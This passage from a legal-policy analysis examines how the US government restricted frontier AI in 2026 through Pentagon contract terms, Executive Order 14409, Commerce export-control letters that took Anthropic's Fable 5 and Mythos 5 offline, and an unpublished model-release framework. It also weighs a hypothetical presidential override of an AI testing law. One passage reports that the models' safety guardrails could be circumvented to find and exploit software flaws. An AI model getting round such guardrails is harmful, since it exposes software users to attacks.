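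A clause allowing all lawful uses also does not necessarily remove every safeguard, because the company can still deliver a model that declines some requests. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly in that deal as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, and too few facts have been published to show whether he was right.

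The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers more reason to accept the clause. A company that insists on a limit now risks losing the sale and also having the department keep its products out of every other contractor's defence work. CCIA, an advocate on the issue, argues that the decision turns a safeguard against foreign spying into a means of coercion in procurement.

### Why a vendor's limit is not regulation

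Contract terms mattered so much because no statute directly addresses the two uses. Congress has not banned lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive allows them after senior review. Surveillance laws regulate how agencies collect and share information but barely address what a model may infer from it. For a while, Anthropic's usage policy was the only written rule that prohibited the military outright from using Claude for either purpose.

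The restriction was still a fragile private promise. It applied only to one company's models, so the department could avoid it by switching suppliers. Anthropic could also have relaxed it at any time, as it had already agreed to do with most of its other restrictions. No inspector checked compliance, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. The people under surveillance had no contract to enforce.

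President Trump's June memorandum on national-security AI further weakens such promises by telling agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable or restrict a system the military depends on. A statute would avoid these weaknesses. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would apply to all eight new suppliers as well as Anthropic, and "all lawful uses" would no longer include such surveillance.

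## Government orders on model release in 2026 and the emergency powers behind them

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with a model it had bought. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different national-security power to control who could use Anthropic's models. The order showed how far officials can stretch an existing statute to control AI, though it did not free the military from any rule. A president who wanted to override a future AI law might try to stretch other statutes similarly.

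### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with cybersecurity.

Section 3 gave officials until 1 August to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting civilian officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. An AGI-class system almost certainly would, since hacking is cognitive work.

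Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners get the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

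Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This means only that section 3 gives agencies no new power to impose such requirements, although Defense One took it to mean that agencies may not impose licences. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' authority under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

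### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or letting any foreign national use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the licence requirement the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

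According to press reports that the law firm cites, an American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safety guardrails. Without the guardrails, the models could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

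Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. It also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase that was not explained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce then lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them.

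OpenAI held back a model during the same weeks. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, saying officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the company did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

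### How the export-control power works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so a company may need a licence before a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office can work on it.

Commerce usually publishes the list of items it controls, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule. A letter takes effect at once, and wilful violations of the act carry up to 20 years in prison,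 so a company has a strong reason to comply with a letter before challenging it.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817 of title 50 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

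There are some serious objections to using either provision in this way:

- **The item.** Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or source code. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify the other item.
- **The export.** Someone in Toronto who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not a copy of Claude. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce took the position that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill now in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the power is missing.
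- **The breadth.** The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Lutnick applied it to every foreign national in the world.

Section 4817 directs the president to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process that includes public comment, and the interim controls are for technologies identified that way. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may have meant that the letter needed no review because officials had already identified the technology. If they had not, Lutnick's first ground looks weak.

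The government's case is stronger on the facts than on the statute. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking ability gave officials some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. A published rule might have taken months, during which those services could have used the models freely. Is-informed letters exist for such emergencies. But Congress wrote the power with shipments in mind, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described extending it to the mere use of a model as unprecedented.

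### Why courts have little say

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that act, including its provisions on court review. Anthropic could still have argued that the letter violated the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech, or that Lutnick had acted wholly outside his powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass because it rarely succeeds.

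Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued instead, asking a court to block the order on grounds including that it went beyond the statute. Commerce lifted the controls within weeks, so the government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide. A judge could still hear the case if Commerce seemed likely to impose similar controls again and lift them before a court could rule. No ruling on the merits is publicly known, and Lutnick's reading of the statute remains untested.

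Congress also had limited information about the order. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask about it, and relied on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts" to describe the order's legal basis.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. He argued the point at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He wrote that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached the same conclusion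 in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The administration says developers take part by choice. Trump disclaimed licensing in the order, and officials describe the June letter as a response to a specific danger under an existing law. Conner calls the letter a stark contradiction of the order. The letter is inconsistent with the order's tone but not with its text, because section 3(c) restricts only what officials may do under section 3.

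For less than three weeks, the law forbade Anthropic to act without permission, so it needed a licence in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI did not need one, since it agreed to a request and no public document shows that anyone had ordered it to wait. Conner also suggests that the administration was punishing companies for refusing its requests. This is harder to establish, because the framework did not exist on 12 June and Lutnick gave a different reason.

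Conner's argument is much stronger as a prediction of what companies will do next. If Google released a model that the NSA would consider covered without offering the government access, it would face no penalty under Executive Order 14409. But Commerce could send Google an is-informed letter the same day, and Google would have no quick way to have a judge block it. Companies that watched Anthropic go offline know this, so they have a good reason to offer access voluntarily.

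One limit on the comparison with licensing is that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it expressly exempts released open models. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing its weights, although nobody can recall a model after that. Export rules are of little help because they generally do not apply to published technology. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, found that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

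The other limit is that an openly mandatory scheme would probably fail in court. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create one without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried. That may be why the arrangement remains informal, since it is much harder for a company to challenge a request it has already accepted than to challenge an order.

### The unpublished framework

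A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration did not plan to publish the final text, and many firms it had not invited to its briefings did not know what was in it. Fortune (2026) reported, though, that the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

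Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios, it applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, which involves several offices, developers and officials must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log who uses it. Officials asked companies for versions close to the planned release. This makes sense for testing, but it means the government sees a model only after its developer has built it and perhaps used it internally for months.

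Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September.

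Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of withheld documents that came with the refusal. The 30 records total 60 pages. The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government says disclosing the withheld material could cause grave damage to national security.

Most of the listed records are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a model. The first dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The group had also asked for records that identify the legal authority for the scheme. The government listed one, a May draft of an executive order on AI security. Officials have not publicly named a statute as the basis for the scheme.

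### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories promise "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

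The promises cover how companies police themselves, and none of the reported terms covers how the government tests or uses the models it buys. The table compares the accord and the two earlier measures with the other cases on the same five questions.

| Question | Order 14409 and its framework | Letter of 12 June | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Closed models with advanced cyber abilities | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Safety controls at six companies |
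| Is it codified? | No | No, though the export statute is | No |
| Does it release the military from a rule? | No | No | No |
| Who can invoke or waive it? | Developers choose whether to take part; the president can revoke the order | The commerce secretary | The companies, at the cost of some embarrassment |
| Who reviews that? | No known outside body | Courts, on narrow grounds | No court; outside evaluators examine the companies |

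### A president who ignores a testing law

All these measures restrained companies, whereas a general override would let the president exempt the military from an AI law Congress had passed. No known statute gives him that power, but he might still claim it, so a case is worth working through.

Suppose that in 2028 Congress bars every federal agency, expressly including the Department of Defense, from using an AGI-class system until an independent laboratory has tested it. The act has no defence exemption or waiver. The president then orders a regional headquarters to plan an air campaign with an untested system.

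A court would start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he thought would cut off supplies to the troops. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Later courts have adopted the method in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which compares what the president did with what Congress wanted.

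| What Congress has done | President's power, in Jackson's scheme | Example with the campaign planner | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act | At its greatest | The testing law lets the president waive a test in an emergency, and he does | Settled: almost certainly lawful |
| Neither authorised nor prohibited it | Uncertain; Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" | There is no testing law, and he orders the headquarters to use the planner | Fairly settled: he has no AI statute to break, though the law of war still applies |
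| Prohibited it | At its "lowest ebb" | The testing law has no waiver, and he orders the headquarters to use the planner anyway | The method is settled; the result is conjecture |

The second row describes the law today, since there is no general AI law for a president to override.

In the third row, the president can win only if the Constitution gives him power over the matter that Congress cannot limit. His best argument is that he is commander-in-chief, and that commanding includes choosing how to plan an attack. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that Congress cannot interfere with the conduct of campaigns. Presidents have occasionally won in this position. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the executive disregard a statute on how passports describe Jerusalem, because only the president can recognise foreign governments.

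Congress has a good case for limiting the president's war powers. The Constitution gives it the power to raise armies, pay for them and make rules for governing them. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a Navy captain followed the president's instructions and seized a ship coming from a French port, when Congress had authorised seizures only of ships going to one. The Supreme Court held the captain liable for damages. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), it struck down military commissions that did not comply with statutes, and noted that the president may not disregard limits that Congress has properly placed on his war powers.

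Title 10 of the U.S. Code also already bars major weapons from full production until they have undergone realistic operational tests, and nobody seriously argues that this usurps the president's command. But such testing laws regulate how the Pentagon buys and builds weapons, whereas the hypothetical act would regulate what a headquarters may use on a given day, which is closer to the conduct of a campaign.

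Timing would probably matter a lot. If the headquarters wanted the planner for an exercise next spring, the president would have few grounds for disregarding the statute. If missiles were already in the air and only the untested system was fast enough to coordinate the defence, he could also rely on his recognised power to repel sudden attacks, and few judges would want to second-guess him. Most real cases would fall somewhere between. Congress could improve its chances of prevailing by forbidding the department to buy, install or spend money on an untested system, instead of regulating its use in battle.

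The president's power as commander-in-chief is more limited when he needs something from a company. Truman relied on that power when he seized steel mills in wartime, but the Court held that it did not let him take private property at home to keep production going. Seizing a developer's data centre to obtain an untested model would closely resemble Truman's seizure, while ordering soldiers to use a model the Army already has would not.

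### What the emergency statutes add

Presidents often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. They must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. They may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could, for example, freeze the assets of a foreign firm that had stolen a model's weights.

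The act would be more useful for restricting a model than for deploying an untested one. It covers transactions with a foreign element and does not authorize the president to suspend another statute or excuse an agency from a test. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. After that ruling, a court is unlikely to read the act as allowing a military exemption from an AI law.

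The act does not allow the president to regulate the exchange of information and informational materials, which could limit its use even for restricting models. Judges relied partly on this limit in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Whether a model's weights or answers are informational materials is an open question.

Other emergency powers are scattered across many statutes. Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president use these powers, but only the ones he specifies. Congress could write an emergency waiver into a future AI act, which would put the president in the situation described in the first row of the table. The Defense Production Act might help him obtain a model, but nothing in it plainly excuses the military from testing one.

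Some of the speculation about a hidden override concerns presidential emergency action documents, draft orders that officials have kept ready for a catastrophe since the 1950s. The government has not published any current ones, and one of them might deal with AI. Signing it would not give the president a power that the Constitution and the statutes withhold, but outsiders might not learn for a long time that he had signed it.

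### Who could take the president to court

A federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Congress can create a right to sue, but it cannot waive the injury requirement. Very few people might be able to challenge an illegal order to use an untested planner, even if the order harmed many.

| Possible plaintiff | Main obstacle | Prospects |
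|---|---|---|
| A citizen who thinks the planner is dangerous | Shares the grievance with everyone else (*Schlesinger*, 1974) | Almost none |
| A member of Congress | Individual legislators usually cannot sue over a loss of legislative power (*Raines v. Byrd*, 1997) | Poor; a whole chamber might do better |
| An officer ordered to use the planner | Courts avoid supervising military orders | Poor, though the officer could refuse and argue at a court-martial that the order was illegal |
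| The owner of a foreign factory that the planner wrongly targeted | Courts treat the choice of targets as a political question (*El-Shifa*, 2010) | Poor |
| A developer whose tested system lost the contract to the untested one | Must have had a real chance of winning | Fairly good |
| A company forced to hand over its model | Few on standing | Good, but the case would be about the seizure and not the missing test |

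*El-Shifa* is a discouraging precedent for people who want courts to review military strikes. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan with cruise missiles. The plant's owners maintained that they had no connection with terrorism, but the appeals court refused to decide whether the strike was justified. The court would also have refused if an AI system had picked the plant.

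The losing developer has the most promising case. Federal law lets a losing bidder challenge a violation of statute "in connection with a procurement", and the developer could argue that the Pentagon bought a system it was not allowed to use. The claim would be weaker if the Army had bought the system years earlier or built it in-house.

Secrecy could defeat any of these suits, because the plaintiff would have to know about the order and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did in the Groom Lake litigation. A president might therefore be able to ignore a testing law without a court ever confirming that he had the authority to do so. Congress would then have to rely on its control of funding, or on a requirement that the department report every untested system.

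### Whether the proposed federal laws would cover the military

The imaginary act named the Department of Defense. The leading proposals mostly concern companies.

The House discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is the most detailed proposal. According to EY, the accounting and consulting firm, the draft is more than 250 pages long and would require third-party audits of frontier developers, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. EY's summary mentions neither a defence exemption nor any duty on agencies that use the models. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

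In November 2026, Amodei proposed tougher rules for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It is unclear whether Amodei would apply these rules to a government laboratory that trained its own model. Someone would also have to decide whether officials should use their power to stop dangerous training when the project is their own.

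Conner recommends that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this proposal. The proposal would fix much of what went wrong in June, because Anthropic could have sought court review, but it would not require the Pentagon to do any testing.

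Suppose Congress enacted a typical developer law with no defence clause, and the armed forces then acquired three frontier models. A company sells the first to both the Army and the public. That company would have to obtain the audits the law requires, and the Army would benefit from them without having any duties. A company builds the second only for the Army. The law would probably cover that company too, unless its definitions covered only publicly released models. A Department of Energy laboratory trains the third, and the law might not apply to the laboratory, since courts presume that a "person" does not include the federal government.

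In all three cases the Army could use the model for a purpose that no auditor had considered. Laws that regulate developers usually don't cover uses after the sale, such as planning an air campaign. If Congress wants a test before that use, it will have to impose a duty on the user and explicitly include the Department of Defense, which could then seek an exemption.
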